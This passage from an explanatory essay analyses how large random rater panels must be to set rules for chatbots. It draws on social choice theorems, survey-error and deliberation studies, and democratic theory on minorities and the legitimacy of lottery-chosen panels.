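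Some random panels were much worse than average, especially in the American survey, where about 8.3% of people had exactly the same traits. A random panel of ten has a 42% chance of including none of them. Caragiannis and colleagues also tested a method called Fair Greedy Capture, which groups similar people together and draws one member from each group. It had a lower average ratio and avoided most of the outliers. For panels of three or more, they prove that its ratio never exceeds 127 on any draw, whereas an extremely unlucky random panel of 100 in a city of a million can have a ratio of 9,999 or more. The method requires knowing how similar people are. The experiments assumed that people with similar traits have similar preferences, which may not be true of opinions on AI.

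### Why linked rules need more raters

A list of r yes-or-no rules has 2^r possible packages. The natural logarithm of 2^r is about 0.69r, so the panel size known to be enough grows roughly in proportion to the number of linked rules.

The third column uses the constants in the proof by Caragiannis and colleagues to keep the expected increase in social cost to at most 10%. The last column uses Hoeffding's inequality to keep the average cost of the panel's chosen package within 0.1 of the lowest possible, with a 5% chance of failure. This second calculation requires only that each package's cost to each person lies between 0 and 1, so costs don't have to be distances.

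| Linked rules | Possible packages | Raters, costs as distances | Raters, costs from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | about 10,000 | 877 |
| 5 | 32 | about 13,400 | 1,431 |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 17,800 | 2,125 |
| 20 | about a million | about 26,400 | 3,511 |
| 75 | about 4 × 10²² | about 74,100 | 11,135 |

For separable rules, 17 raters keep the expected increase below 10% whether there is one rule or 75. Seventy-five separable rules have 2^75 packages, so a large number of packages doesn't by itself require a larger panel. When rules are separable, we can analyse each one separately and add up the results without comparing packages. The huge figure for a single rule in the third column is mostly due to loose constants in the proof.

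When the options can lie at any distances from people, the number of raters needed must grow somewhat with the number of options. For 2^75 options and an ε of 1/30, Caragiannis and colleagues prove that 162 raters are not always enough, while their other formula gives about 679,000. The number needed could be anywhere between the two. The difficult cases in their proof may not resemble the links between real rules.

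Far fewer raters are enough when rules depend on one another only within small groups. If 75 rules fall into 15 groups of five, and rules in different groups don't affect each other, we can assess each group separately and add up the results. The argument for separable rules then applies to the groups, and about 13,400 raters are enough for the whole list instead of 74,100. A developer could therefore recruit far fewer raters by finding out which rules depend on each other.

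People's views may also vary along fewer dimensions than there are rules. Brustle and colleagues prove that if people and packages are points in a space with t dimensions, a panel on the order of t × log(1/ε) / ε² people is enough, even with infinitely many packages. If five underlying attitudes determined each person's distance to every package, the required panel size would depend on those five dimensions rather than on the 75 rules.

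### Budgets and slates

Brustle and colleagues find similar growth when a panel divides a budget among m projects. Each person's cost lies between 0 and 1 and changes gradually with the allocation. A panel of order m × log(1/ε) / ε² members brings the expected average cost to within ε of the lowest possible, and no decision method can always achieve this with fewer than order m/ε² members. The upper bound again comes from counting the options. There are roughly (1/ε)^m noticeably different budgets, and the logarithm of that number is proportional to m.

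The lower bound comes instead from an example in which projects compete for money in pairs, each person cares about only one project, and slightly more people favour one project in each pair than the other. With 74 projects, a panel of 1,000 has only about 27 members who care about any given pair, too few to detect a small difference in support. The bound for separable rules avoids this problem because every rater has a view on every rule and every rule counts equally for everyone. Rules that each matter to only a few people, such as teachers or programmers, are more like the budget example, so they could require larger panels even if they are separable.

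The guarantee for budgets limits the absolute increase in cost. Brustle and colleagues prove that no panel size can guarantee a limit on the ratio of the cost to the lowest possible cost. In their counterexample, some budget would satisfy everyone completely, so the lowest possible cost is zero and even a small chance of a mistake makes the ratio infinite.

A developer might also want several options at once, such as a set of chatbot personalities for users to choose from. Kehne (2026), in *Proportionality from Sampled Approvals*, asks how many random voters it takes to pick a slate of s options that represents the population. One requirement is that no group making up 1/s of the population supports the same omitted option while approving of nothing on the slate. The number of voters sufficient to pick such a slate grows roughly as s⁴ and with the logarithm of the number of available options,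 and some cases require at least on the order of s³ voters. Doubling the size of the slate could therefore multiply the number of voters needed in the worst case by 8 to 16. Kehne found that fewer voters were enough for real approval votes from participatory budgeting.

### Are preferences distances?

Treating a person's dislike of a package as a distance is less restrictive than it may seem. The triangle inequality holds as long as the strongest dislike anyone has for any package is at most three times the weakest. The agent's permissions meet this condition if each person's dislike is 1 for their favourite pair, 3 for all three permissions together, and somewhere in between for every other package.

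But distances can't represent some plausible preferences. If two people are both completely satisfied with a package, they must be at the same point, so they must be equally dissatisfied with any given alternative. Suppose two people are perfectly happy with a chatbot that never discusses medicines, one because the subject doesn't interest them and the other because bad advice once put them in hospital. Lifting the ban would bother the first person hardly at all and the second a great deal, and no arrangement of points can represent that. The last column of the table still applies to such people.

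A panel also probably wouldn't find the package with the lowest total cost to its members. Brustle and colleagues note that members may run out of time or vote strategically, and that the lowest-cost option overall may be unfair to some of them. Nobody could read all 2^75 packages either. If members only rank the options without indicating how far apart they are, a panel size of the same order guarantees a ratio of about 3 + ε instead of 1 + ε, according to Caragiannis and colleagues. For budgets at least, Brustle and colleagues show that if the panel's choice costs its members at most 20% more than their best option, for example, the population's expected cost is at most 20% above its own minimum, plus ε.

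A panel could realistically compare a few complete packages, each a workable set of linked rules. By the formula behind the last column of the table, comparing four packages would take about 1,015 raters, not many more than the 877 for two. Somebody still has to draft the packages, and the guarantee applies only to how the panel's choice compares with the other three.

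## What a rating records

The panel sizes so far are based on the assumption that people who vote for a rule want it. But raters misclick, skim the question or have a chatbot answer for them. They may also change their minds after a discussion, or approve a sentence that they understand differently from the developer. A developer can use more raters to make up for the problems that only add noise, but other problems shift the result by the same amount however many people vote.

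### Mistakes that cancel out

Suppose each rater votes against their own preference with probability η, whichever side they are on and independently of the other raters. If a fraction q of the population wants a rule, the expected support in the votes is

q(1 − η) + (1 − q)η = 1/2 + (1 − 2η)(q − 1/2).

An error rate of η multiplies the margin by 1 − 2η, so the majority stays on the same side as long as η is below one half. The number of raters needed is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the margin, so k raters with this error rate are about as informative as k(1 − 2η)² raters who never make mistakes. The last column of the table is calculated from binomial probabilities.

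| Chance of a mistake (η) | 100 raters count as | Chance that 101 raters get a 60–40 rule wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 2% |
| 5% | 81 | 3% |
| 10% | 64 | 5% |
| 20% | 36 | 11% |
| 30% | 16 | 21% |

Someone who answers at random is right half the time, so if a fifth of a panel does this, η is 10%.

This rule of thumb works for fairly close votes. On nearly unanimous rules, mistakes mainly affect small panels. If everybody wants a rule, three raters reject it 2.8% of the time when η is 10% and 10.4% of the time when η is 20%. The lowest possible social cost for such a rule is zero, so the social-cost ratio has no upper limit and the theorem's guarantee fails. In practice, a panel of 101 almost never makes this error.

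A developer can estimate η by asking raters the same question twice. If a share A of the pairs of answers match, and the mistakes are independent, then k raters count as k(2A − 1) raters who make no mistakes. A match rate of 82% means η is 10%.

People's answers change a good deal when they are asked again, even without discussion. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) studied events in which people answered a survey, discussed the topics and answered again. Two of the events, both run with Meta, had control groups who answered twice without discussion. For every pair of people, Goyal and colleagues checked whether the one who gave the higher score the first time, on a scale from 0 to 10, also did so the second time. The rank correlations they report imply that, on the median question, about 35% of pairs in one control group and 31% in the other switched order. Among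 people who took part in the discussions, the figures were only slightly higher, at 38% and 34%.

These percentages suggest that a single score is a rough measure of what someone thinks. They are not estimates of η, because some people may have thought the matter over between surveys, and moving from 8 to 7 would not change a yes-or-no vote.

### Mistakes that raters share

Suppose 45% of people want a chatbot to remember past conversations, but the question doesn't mention that the company will store them. Because of this omission, a fifth of the people who would otherwise object vote yes, which raises support in the votes to 56%. A larger panel is then more likely to pass the rule. If a fifth of the people on each side had instead pressed the wrong button, support would have been 47%, and a large enough panel would have rejected the rule. A mistake that pushes people in one direction has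 the same effect as selection bias, even if the panel is a perfect random draw.

Raters who use the same AI tool to answer can also make the same mistake. Xu and Malkin (2026, *A Penny for Your Prompts*) surveyed 250 Americans about drones and privacy in July and August 2025, recruiting them through Prolific and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, two websites where people do tasks for pay. Software recorded participants' typing, copying and pasting. Xu and Malkin suspected AI use if a participant both copied survey text and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, pasted text for every open question, or admitted to using AI.

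By these criteria, 8% of the 50 people who took the standard survey on Prolific had used AI, compared with 84% of the 49 on Mechanical Turk. Nobody on Prolific admitted using AI. The criteria are indirect, since some people may write their own answers in another program and paste them in.

The suspected AI users did not give a chatbot's answers to every question. Only 67% of them passed a multiple-choice comprehension check, compared with 91% of the other participants, although every chatbot that Xu and Malkin tried got it right. Xu and Malkin suspect that some people used AI for the written answers and clicked through the rest without much attention. The suspected users' answers differed significantly from the others' on six of nine multiple-choice questions about drones. For example, they were more comfortable with drones filming in private spaces such as bedrooms, and less in favour of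 strict rules on data. However, judging by the percentages, 41 of the 46 suspected users were on Mechanical Turk, while nearly everyone else was on Prolific, so the comparison can't separate the effect of AI from other differences between the two sites.

When raters use AI to answer, the effect on the vote depends on whether their answers are random or all the same. If 8% of raters answer at random, the panel loses only about 15% of its effective number of raters. If that 8% instead copy the same AI tool's answer, and that answer is yes, a rule can pass with 46% support among the other raters.

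It is difficult to prevent people from using AI. When Xu and Malkin asked 50 people on Prolific not to use it, they flagged none for suspected AI use. They had flagged only four without the request, so the difference could be chance. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk seemed to reduce AI use, but 29% of participants then gave very poor answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data. Removing people who finished suspiciously fast would not have helped either, because suspected AI users tended to take longer than others.

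Xu and Malkin found no participants using AI agents, which can complete a whole survey in a web browser. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, generated AI responses to three real surveys. Existing detectors easily recognised crude AI use but did little better than chance when an agent imitated one person throughout a survey. The agents still left traces in their behaviour, and combining several of these gave an average score 0.14 higher than the best existing detector's, on a standard measure of detection where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Wang and colleagues note that targeted instructions to the agent can remove individual traces.

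### When members talk to each other

Influence between people can make a random panel less accurate if it happens after the panel is drawn, but not if it happens before. If one persuasive panel member wins over a table of ten, choosing that person changes several votes.

Let ρ be the correlation between the votes of two people at the same table, and let s be the number of people per table. If one vote has variance v, the total number of yes votes at a table has variance

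sv + s(s − 1)ρv.

The first term is the variance for independent votes, and the second adds a contribution from every pair. Averaged over all the tables, the variance of the panel's vote share is v/k multiplied by

1 + (s − 1)ρ.

Statisticians call this factor the design effect. Dividing k by it gives the effective number of raters. The table shows this number for 100 people in three arrangements.

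| Correlation ρ | Tables of five | Tables of ten | One group of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.02 | 93 | 85 | 34 |
| 0.05 | 83 | 69 | 17 |
| 0.20 | 56 | 36 | 5 |
| 1 | 20 | 10 | 1 |

The bottom row shows the extreme case, where everyone at a table votes alike. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* describes the same case for medical surveys, where studying a second patient from a practice adds nothing if all its patients are identical. The effective number for a single group cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 20 for a ρ of 0.05, however large the group is. A developer who uses separate tables can keep raising the effective number by adding more of them.

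*Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* reports that ρ is usually between 0 and 0.20, though the range is very wide. These values come from research on existing groups, such as seminar classes, whose members may be alike from the start. When people are assigned to tables at random, ρ is about zero before anyone speaks, but discussion can raise it. On a 0 to 10 scale, ρ would be about 0.05 if individual answers typically varied by three points and table averages by 0.7.

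Goyal and colleagues found signs of such influence in 116 online discussion rooms at an event for American colleges in 2021. A language model labelled each of 6,232 statements as opposing a proposal (0), neutral (1) or supporting it (2). In rooms where the average label was half a point higher, members' opinions shifted about 0.8 points further towards support on a scale from 0 to 10. The difference was about 0.6 points among people who had said nothing about the proposal, so it did not come only from speakers voting as they had spoken. Supportive statements were associated with larger shifts when they included examples.

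This was not an experiment, however. The briefing materials may have changed people's minds before the discussion. If people then said what they already thought, the discussion in a room would predict the shift without having caused it.

### Present opinion or considered opinion

Deliberation also changes what a panel's vote is supposed to match, since Fishkin's target is the population's opinion after deliberation. *Deliberative Distortions?* (Luskin, Sood and colleagues, 2022) defines a more demanding target, "full-consideration" attitudes, which are the ones people would hold if they had unlimited information and reflected on it without limit. A survey of first impressions can miss either target even if every rater reports their opinion perfectly.

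In November 2025, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026), which Fishkin directs, ran an event with Meta on AI glasses. These glasses can record and interpret what the wearer sees. The 319 participants, a sample designed to represent the US population, filled in a survey and then received briefing materials with arguments for and against each proposal. They discussed the proposals in small video groups, where software managed the speaking order, and questioned experts with competing views. Afterwards they retook the survey. The table leaves out people who placed themselves in the middle.

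| Proposal | Support, before and after | Oppose, before and after | No opinion, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses record only when the user tells them to | 72.5% → 85.5% | 8.5% → 3.4% | 10.0% → 1.9% |
| Glasses decide for themselves when to record | 18.2% → 16.0% | 54.7% → 72.7% | 13.3% → 3.9% |
| Workplaces and schools set their own rules | 62.7% → 80.4% | 20.6% → 8.5% | 6.7% → 1.7% |
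| Governments decide about use in public | 31.6% → 38.9% | 48.8% → 46.4% | 10.6% → 3.2% |
| No rules for use in public | 35.8% → 24.3% | 47.9% → 64.5% | 8.3% → 0.4% |

Some of these changes are large, but a panel voting without deliberating would have reached the same yes-or-no decisions. The lab published before-and-after figures for 27 proposals on what the glasses may record and who should decide how people use them. On every proposal, the larger side before the discussion was also the larger side afterwards, and the share of all participants in support never moved from one side of 50% to the other.

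Deliberation changed how many raters it would take to identify the majority. Among people who took a side on having no rules in public, supporters fell from 43% to 27%. Limiting the chance of a wrong decision to 5% takes about 127 random raters at the first split but only about a dozen at the second. That reduction is far larger than the increase needed to offset a modest design effect. But discussion can also narrow a majority. When the survey asked about glasses ten years from now that choose what to record but ask permission first, supporters led opponents by 19 points before the discussion and by only 5 afterwards.

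The changes may not all be due to deliberation, since people might have given somewhat different answers the second time anyway. A control group answered both surveys without taking part in the event, but the published comparison covers only that group's answers to the first survey. Because all participants saw the same briefing materials, a slanted presentation could also have moved the whole panel in one direction. The lab had an advisory committee check the materials, but a stronger test would be to run two panels with independently chosen materials and experts and see whether they reached the same decisions.

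Deliberation may also bring AI users and non-users closer together. In an earlier forum on chatbots, non-users were much less willing than users to let a chatbot be offensive. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) reports that the two groups generally moved towards each other. But both groups took part in that forum. A panel of users only would not hear non-users' arguments, so deliberation might do much less to correct its bias.

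People who have considered a question at length often attach conditions to their answers. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes another event, held in November 2025, in which 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents. Participants were cautious about using agents for medical or financial tasks, but more open to it with safeguards, such as requiring the user to approve an action before the agent completes it. A yes-or-no vote on "agents may handle financial tasks" would not record that condition.

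### Approving words and approving applications

Even a carefully considered vote for a rule records approval of its wording, which people may understand differently. Suppose 80% of a panel approves a university policy against speech that "creates a hostile environment". Half of the supporters think it bans a professor from displaying a pro-police flag on an office door, and the other half think it doesn't. Whether the university then bans or allows the flag, only 40% of the panel voted for the policy with that interpretation in mind.

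Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) measured such disagreement in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*. They wrote 20 university speech policies, ranging from a specific ban on inciting imminent lawless action to a statement that the university "affirms its commitment to truth". They also summarised 20 real disputes, including one about a flag like this. Each policy had 30 raters, divided equally among Republicans, Democrats and independents. Each rater took two policies and, for all 20 disputes, judged whether each policy permitted the conduct and whether it prohibited it. About 7% of participants failed an attention check and were replaced.

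The two questions together produce one score. A rater who says that the policy permits the conduct and does not prohibit it scores 1, and a rater who says the reverse scores 0. Answering yes to both or no to both gives one half. If x is the average score for a case, the disagreement on that case is

4x(1 − x),

and a policy's ambiguity is the average over its cases. The result is 0 when everyone gives the same clear answer and 1 when the average is one half. With 24 raters at 1 and six at 0, for example, x is 0.8 and the disagreement is 0.64. The measure also reaches 1 if all 30 raters are unsure. That is sensible, because a policy that nobody can apply is no clearer than one that divides its readers into two camps.

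Dong and colleagues studied four public consultations on the Polis website, one about ride-hailing in Taiwan and three about climate policy in Austria. More ambiguous statements were not significantly better at winning over both of the main opinion groups, even though vague wording lets people read what they like into it. In a separate British experiment, an AI system wrote statements intended to find common ground among small groups. When the statements were more ambiguous, fewer people strongly agreed and more slightly agreed or were neutral, while the share who disagreed hardly changed.

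For these comparisons, Dong and colleagues used language models to invent the cases and simulate the raters. They checked this method against human raters only on the university policies, where the two rankings correlated moderately (0.48). The results are therefore only weak evidence that vagueness doesn't attract votes. Either way, high support for a rule doesn't show that its supporters agree on what it means.

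AI models also disagree about how to interpret written rules for AI systems. Dong and colleagues cite research in which different interpreters of the same principles agreed only 73% of the time.

A developer can check how people read a rule by giving a panel the rule and some cases, then asking what the rule requires in each case and what the rater would want to happen. Answers to the first question reveal ambiguous wording, while answers to the second reveal cases in which the rule is clear but people dislike its result. Clearer wording would solve only the first problem.

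Finding ambiguous wording takes fewer raters than settling the cases. Ratings from 8 simulated raters on 15 cases put the 20 university policies in nearly the same order as ratings from 30 simulated raters on 20 cases. But if 30 randomly drawn people vote on 20 cases, the formula for settled rules gives a margin of 33 points, so only majorities above 83% are secure. Reducing the margin to 10 points would take 335 people.

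## Minorities, strength of feeling and the authority of a panel

A random panel whose members all vote as they wish can still decide every rule against the same people. The social-cost ratio does not measure this, because it compares total numbers of unwanted decisions without accounting for who receives them.

### The same people lose every time

Suppose 100 rules for a chatbot each split the population 60–40. If different people lose on each rule, nearly everyone ends up with about 40 unwanted decisions. If the same 40% lose every time, they get 100 each and everyone else gets none. The average is 40 in both cases, and no other set of decisions would lower it, so a vote by everyone has a ratio of 1 in both.

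Larger panels are worse for such a permanent minority. One randomly chosen person has a 40% chance of belonging to it, and would then decide all the rules its way. A panel of 11 has a 25% chance of siding with the minority, and a panel of 101 only a 2.1% chance. Quotas can remove even this chance. If exactly 40 of 100 panel members have to come from the minority, the panel matches the population's split and the minority loses every vote.

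Meir and colleagues state that fair representation of minorities is not one of their aims. They treat the panel only as a step towards a decision that applies to everyone.

The two sides could instead take turns. If the majority gets its way on 60 rules and the minority on 40, each person in the majority gets 40 unwanted decisions and each person in the minority gets 60. The average rises from 40 to 48, a social-cost ratio of 1.2. A developer might well accept 20% more unwanted decisions for a fairer distribution, but it would have to find a fair way to choose which 40 rules the minority decides.

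### When most people lose most votes

The people who do badly can even be a majority. In this example, five people vote on whether a chatbot may joke, use emojis and call users by their first names.

| Person | Jokes | Emojis | First names | Unwanted decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | yes | no | no | 2 |
| Jonas | no | yes | no | 2 |
| Kofi | no | no | yes | 2 |
| Lena | yes | yes | yes | 0 |
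| Mei | yes | yes | yes | 0 |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | |

Each rule passes by 3 to 2, yet Ines, Jonas and Kofi each lose on two of the three rules. If the group rejected all three, each of them would lose on only one, but Lena and Mei would lose on all three, and the total number of unwanted decisions would rise from 6 to 9. Three of the five people would therefore vote against the package that produces the fewest unwanted decisions.

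According to *The Price of Majority Support* (2022), the philosopher G. E. M. Anscombe introduced this paradox, which is now named after her. Random panels reproduce it. If a large population consists of these five types in equal numbers, every rule has 60% support, and a panel of 101 accepts all three more than 93% of the time.

The paradox cannot occur if the winning side averages at least three quarters of the voters across the rules. If more than half the people lost on more than half the rules, more than a quarter of all votes would be on the losing side, so the winning sides would average less than three quarters. *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote* (2023) mentions that the paradox also cannot occur if every two people disagree on less than about 41% of the rules. The statements that Anthropic selected for its public constitution probably avoid the paradox, since they had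 broad support in both opinion groups.

A group can also look for a compromise. *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer, 2025) assumes that people support a package if they agree with more than half of it, with important rules counting for more. If everyone gives the rules the same weights, some package always has at least as many supporters as opponents and agrees with the majority on rules that carry more than half of the total weight. The five people could accept jokes and emojis but reject first names. Four of them would then get their way on two of the three rules, but Kofi would lose on all three. The group would have 7 unwanted decisions in total instead of 6.

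This guarantee fails when people weigh the rules differently. Baharav and colleagues construct cases where people use only two sets of weights, yet every package with enough support is far from the majority's decisions.

### How much people care

Suppose that 51% of people mildly want a rule and the other 49% oppose it ten times as strongly. For every 100 people, accepting the rule does 490 units of harm and rejecting it does 51. A vote by everyone accepts the rule, which does 9.6 times the minimum harm. A random panel of 101 does about 6 times the minimum on average, because it sides with the minority 42% of the time. Letting one randomly chosen person decide does slightly better, averaging 5.4 times the minimum.

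If a minority makes up a share p of the population and its members care w times as strongly as everyone else, following the majority does more harm than following the minority when w is greater than (1 − p)/p.

| Minority share | Following the majority does more harm if the minority cares more than |
|---|---|
| 49% | 1.04 times as strongly |
| 40% | 1.5 times as strongly |
| 30% | 2.3 times as strongly |
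| 10% | 9 times as strongly |
| 1% | 99 times as strongly |

The last row could describe a rule that lets a chatbot show flashing animations, which mildly entertain most people but can give a few people seizures.

Some voting systems let people express how much they care. Baharav and colleagues mention storable votes, which people can save for the decisions that matter most to them, and quadratic voting, in which people buy votes with a fixed budget of credits. In quadratic voting, one vote takes 1 credit, two take 4 and ten take 100, so each additional vote on the same rule takes more credits than the last.

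The difference matters when a small group concentrates its votes. Suppose a panel of 100 decides 25 rules, and five members care about only one of them while the rest care equally about all 25. With 25 storable votes each, the five cast 125 votes on their rule and the other 95 members cast one each, so the small group wins by 125 to 95. In a quadratic vote with 100 credits each, the five can cast ten votes each on that rule and the others two each, so the small group loses by 50 to 190. If the group had 49 members, it would win by 490 to 102.

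A small panel can be enough in that last case. With five random members, the 49% win 97% of the time because they need only one supporter on the panel. By contrast, finding the simple majority in a 51–49 split takes about 6,800 raters for a 5% chance of error. A small panel can also miss a tiny group entirely. If flashing animations endanger 1% of people, a random panel of 100 has a 37% chance of including none of them, and reducing that chance to 5% takes about 300 people.

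Both systems give everyone the same number of votes or credits, so even with enough raters, a ballot can show which rules matter most to a person but not whether that person has more at stake than others. In the quadratic vote above, each person at risk of seizures could cast only five times as many votes as any other panel member, so this 1% of the panel would still lose overwhelmingly. People may also save their votes for close contests, and then their vote counts no longer measure how strongly they feel.

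### Something for every large group

Some decisions allow several winners, for instance when a developer chooses ten priorities for its next model. The developer can then try to include something for every sufficiently large group.

The basic version of this is the requirement for slates described earlier, which social choice theorists call justified representation. If a slate has s items, no group making up 1/s of the population may agree on a missing item while approving of none of the items chosen.

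A simple method achieves this when everyone's views are known. It chooses the item with the most supporters, sets those people aside, and repeats this with the rest until it has chosen s items. If this left out a group that agreed on a missing item and made up 1/s of the population, each of the s choices would have satisfied at least another 1/s. Together they would have satisfied everyone, including that group, so no such group can remain.

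Suppose 60% of people approve of the same ten items and the other 40% all approve of ten different ones. Choosing the ten most popular items gives the 40% nothing. The basic version of justified representation requires only one item for them. A stronger version, called EJR+, makes a group's share proportional to its size, so the 40% get four items and the 60% get six.

Kehne's upper bound shows that on the order of s⁴ random voters are enough even for EJR+, and the lower bound shows that the basic version already needs on the order of s³. For ten items, s⁴ is 10,000 and s³ is 1,000, though the actual numbers of voters also depend on constants and logarithms. So many voters are needed because a group making up 1/s of the population has a claim, while a group of 1/(s + 1) may not. With ten items, the developer may therefore have to tell 10% from 9.1%. The difference is about 1/s², and detecting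 it takes on the order of s⁴ people.

A developer that protects only somewhat larger groups, such as those with 1.5/s of the population, needs a panel of order s² at most. Extending the protection to every group with more than 1/(s + 1) of the population makes sampling useless in the worst case. Suppose eleven groups each want a different item, and ten of them have 1,000 members while one has 1,001. A slate of ten has to leave out one item, which can be any except the largest group's, but identifying that group would mean asking practically everyone.

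Such even divisions are probably rare, and real budget votes in Warsaw and Amsterdam needed fewer ballots. The choice of method still mattered in those votes. With samples of up to 250 ballots, choosing items to maximise the number of people who approved of at least one often failed to satisfy EJR+.

A slate works only if its items can coexist. A developer can offer both a blunt and a gentle personality, but a chatbot cannot check every user's age and also check nobody's. For rules that conflict like this, both Anthropic and Konya et al. looked for statements with support across groups. This gives each group something close to a veto instead of a share of the decisions. In a population that always split 60–40 along the same line, hardly any rule would pass, and the developer's existing practice would continue.

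Money is easier to share. Suppose a developer divides a testing budget between two languages, and 60% of users care only about one while 40% care only about the other. If each person's loss is the share of the budget spent on the language they don't use, spending everything on the more popular language gives the lowest average loss, 0.40. But the 40% could take their proportional share of the budget, spend it on their own language and all be better off. A budget is in the core, a standard of fairness, if no group could do this. Dividing the money 60–40 meets that standard and raises the average loss to 0.48, the same increase as taking turns on rules.

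Brustle and colleagues prove that core fairness carries over from a panel to the population. For m projects, they show that a random panel of order

(m × log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)) / ε²

is large enough. If it picks a budget in its own core, then with a probability of at least 1 − δ, no group in the population could make all its members more than ε better off with a share of the budget ε smaller than its share of the population. The proof compares pairs of possible budgets and shows that the share of people who clearly prefer one to the other is nearly the same on the panel as in the population. Any sizeable group with a reason to break away in the population would therefore have a counterpart on the panel.

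This result does not protect groups smaller than ε. The panel also has to aim for a fair budget, since minimising its members' total dissatisfaction would give everything to the larger group. And the theorem applies to divisible budgets, whereas a yes-or-no rule cannot be partly adopted.

### From matching a vote to replacing one

Even a panel that treats minorities fairly makes decisions for people who had no say in them. A three-premise argument based on the theorem might seem to justify this.

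1. A vote by the whole population would have the authority to settle a rule.
2. A random panel decides nearly as the whole population would.
3. A procedure has authority if its decisions are nearly the same as those of another procedure that has it.

Therefore the panel may settle the rule.

The theorem supports only the claim that the panel decides nearly as everyone would, in the sense that it adds few unwanted decisions on average. Real assemblies may not do even that. The political scientist Christopher Achen discusses their record in a symposium, introduced by Mansbridge, on *Open Democracy*, Landemore's 2020 book in favour of government by lottery. He notes that voters have usually rejected assemblies' proposals when publicity was adequate and turnout normal, and he largely blames self-selection among the members. Irish voters did agree with their assemblies on abortion and gay marriage,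 but polls had already shown majorities for change.

The premise that a panel gains authority because its results are similar to the population's is harder to defend. If a statistical model predicted every referendum correctly, few people would let a government cancel the referendums and enact the predictions. People may want a chance to persuade others or to remove those who decide badly, and matching results don't give them either.

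Supporters of lotteries therefore have other arguments. The philosopher Alexander Guerrero, who defended "lottocracy" in 2014, argues that randomly selected citizens would make better decisions than elected politicians. Landemore emphasises equality, since elections favour unusual people while a lottery gives everyone the same chance of power. Her model combines a randomly selected assembly with citizens' initiatives, online participation and referendums on central issues. In the symposium, she adds that the whole system needs occasional referendums to be legitimate, so she does not claim that a sample that matches the population is enough for legitimacy.

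Even if everyone has an equal chance of a seat, that chance can be tiny, such as 1 in 250,000 for a panel of 1,000 drawn from 250 million adults. Cammack, another contributor, prefers meetings that anyone may attend, because people who stay away can be presumed content to let others decide. A lottery also excludes people who badly want to take part.

The legal scholar Ethan Leib suggests that assembly members take an oath, as jurors do, and think of themselves as acting for the public. In a French assembly on climate policy, 35% of the 150 members said they spoke only for themselves, while 22 members (about 15%) said they spoke for the public. Leib's advice may improve an assembly's decisions, but it conflicts with the theorem's assumption that members vote for what they themselves want.

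### Deferring to strangers

The philosopher Cristina Lafont (2017), in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?*, argues against letting panels decide, even if they represent the public perfectly at the start. On a contested question, a representative panel will be divided, and the members who lost the vote will have heard the same evidence as the winners and discussed it for just as long. People outside the panel therefore cannot know which side they would have joined. This undermines the supporters' claim that, because panel members are like the rest of us, we can accept their conclusions as the ones we would have reached ourselves.

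Lafont rejects the weaker claim that the panel's majority is like the majority of the public. She argues that deliberation is meant to change members' opinions, and that once it does, they no longer speak for the actual public. The event on AI glasses described earlier suggests that these changes need not affect decisions, because the larger side stayed the same on all 27 proposals. But if that were always so, a poll would be enough for yes-or-no votes.

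Lafont explains what she means by blind deference in her later replies to critics, *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (2020). People may sensibly defer to a party or campaign group on questions they know nothing about if they have reason to think it shares their values and aims. Their deference is blind if they have no reason to expect the group's decisions to match the ones they would make if they had the relevant information. In Lafont's view, people who are required to accept whatever a panel's majority decides are deferring blindly.

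Asking the public to authorise the panel would not solve the problem. Lafont reads Mansbridge as saying that deference is not blind if citizens have authorised it and can withdraw their consent. Lafont objects that, by this standard, people who let a dictator make every political decision would be living in a democracy as long as they could change their minds later. *On blind deference in Open Democracy* applies a similar argument to Landemore's model and concludes that the model's direct votes give citizens the necessary control, but approving the lottery does not.

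The political theorist Robert Goodin cites a proof by Rae and Taylor that, under certain conditions, majority rule gives a person their way more often than any other rule. Lafont concedes that someone who defers to the majority for this reason is not deferring blindly, because they expect the decisions to match their own views as often as possible.

Almost the same defence applies to a random panel. If rules split the population 60–40 and people don't know which side they will be on, they can expect to get their way 60% of the time from a vote by everyone and 59.6% of the time from a panel of 101. But the defence doesn't work for a permanent minority, whose members know they will lose nearly every time, whether everyone votes or only a panel does.

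Panels can also advise voters instead of deciding for them. Lafont discusses a proposal by Bächtiger and Goldberg, who would let people follow a panel that confirms what they already think but look more closely if it contradicts them or is almost evenly split. She doesn't object, but she worries about voters who have no opinion and copy the panel. They could, for example, raise a proposal's support from 65% to 80% and make opposition to it look much weaker than it is.

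Lafont does think panels could help minorities. If a representative panel adopts a minority's view after hearing the evidence, the minority can cite the result to challenge the majority and reopen the debate.

Lafont's objection to binding panels is weaker when the alternative is a company deciding alone. She is defending the public's right to make its own decisions, but chatbot users already live with rules they did not choose. A binding panel would at least replace company staff with people who resemble the public, provided the company did not control which rules they voted on. It would still not give users the kind of say that Lafont thinks democracy requires.

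### Rules that no majority should decide

Some people don't accept that a vote by the whole population has the authority to settle every rule. If 60% of people wanted a chatbot to refuse service to members of an unpopular religion, a random panel of 101 would approve the rule 98% of the time. The panel's accuracy would not justify the rule, because the majority has no right to make that decision.

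A panel can work within fixed limits. Landemore accepts a constitution that protects certain basic rights from ordinary votes, and a developer could similarly exclude rules that discriminate against people or expose their private data. The theorem still holds for the remaining rules if they are separable. The excluded rules are decided the same way whether the panel or the whole population votes, so they add the same amount to both social costs and cannot increase the ratio.

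Another option is to require more than a simple majority, such as two thirds of the votes. A rule with 60% support would then have only about an 8% chance of passing on a random panel of 101. But this favours whatever happens when no rule passes, and it doesn't protect a group of 5% from everyone else. For small groups with a lot at stake, such as people at risk of seizures, a fixed limit is much safer.

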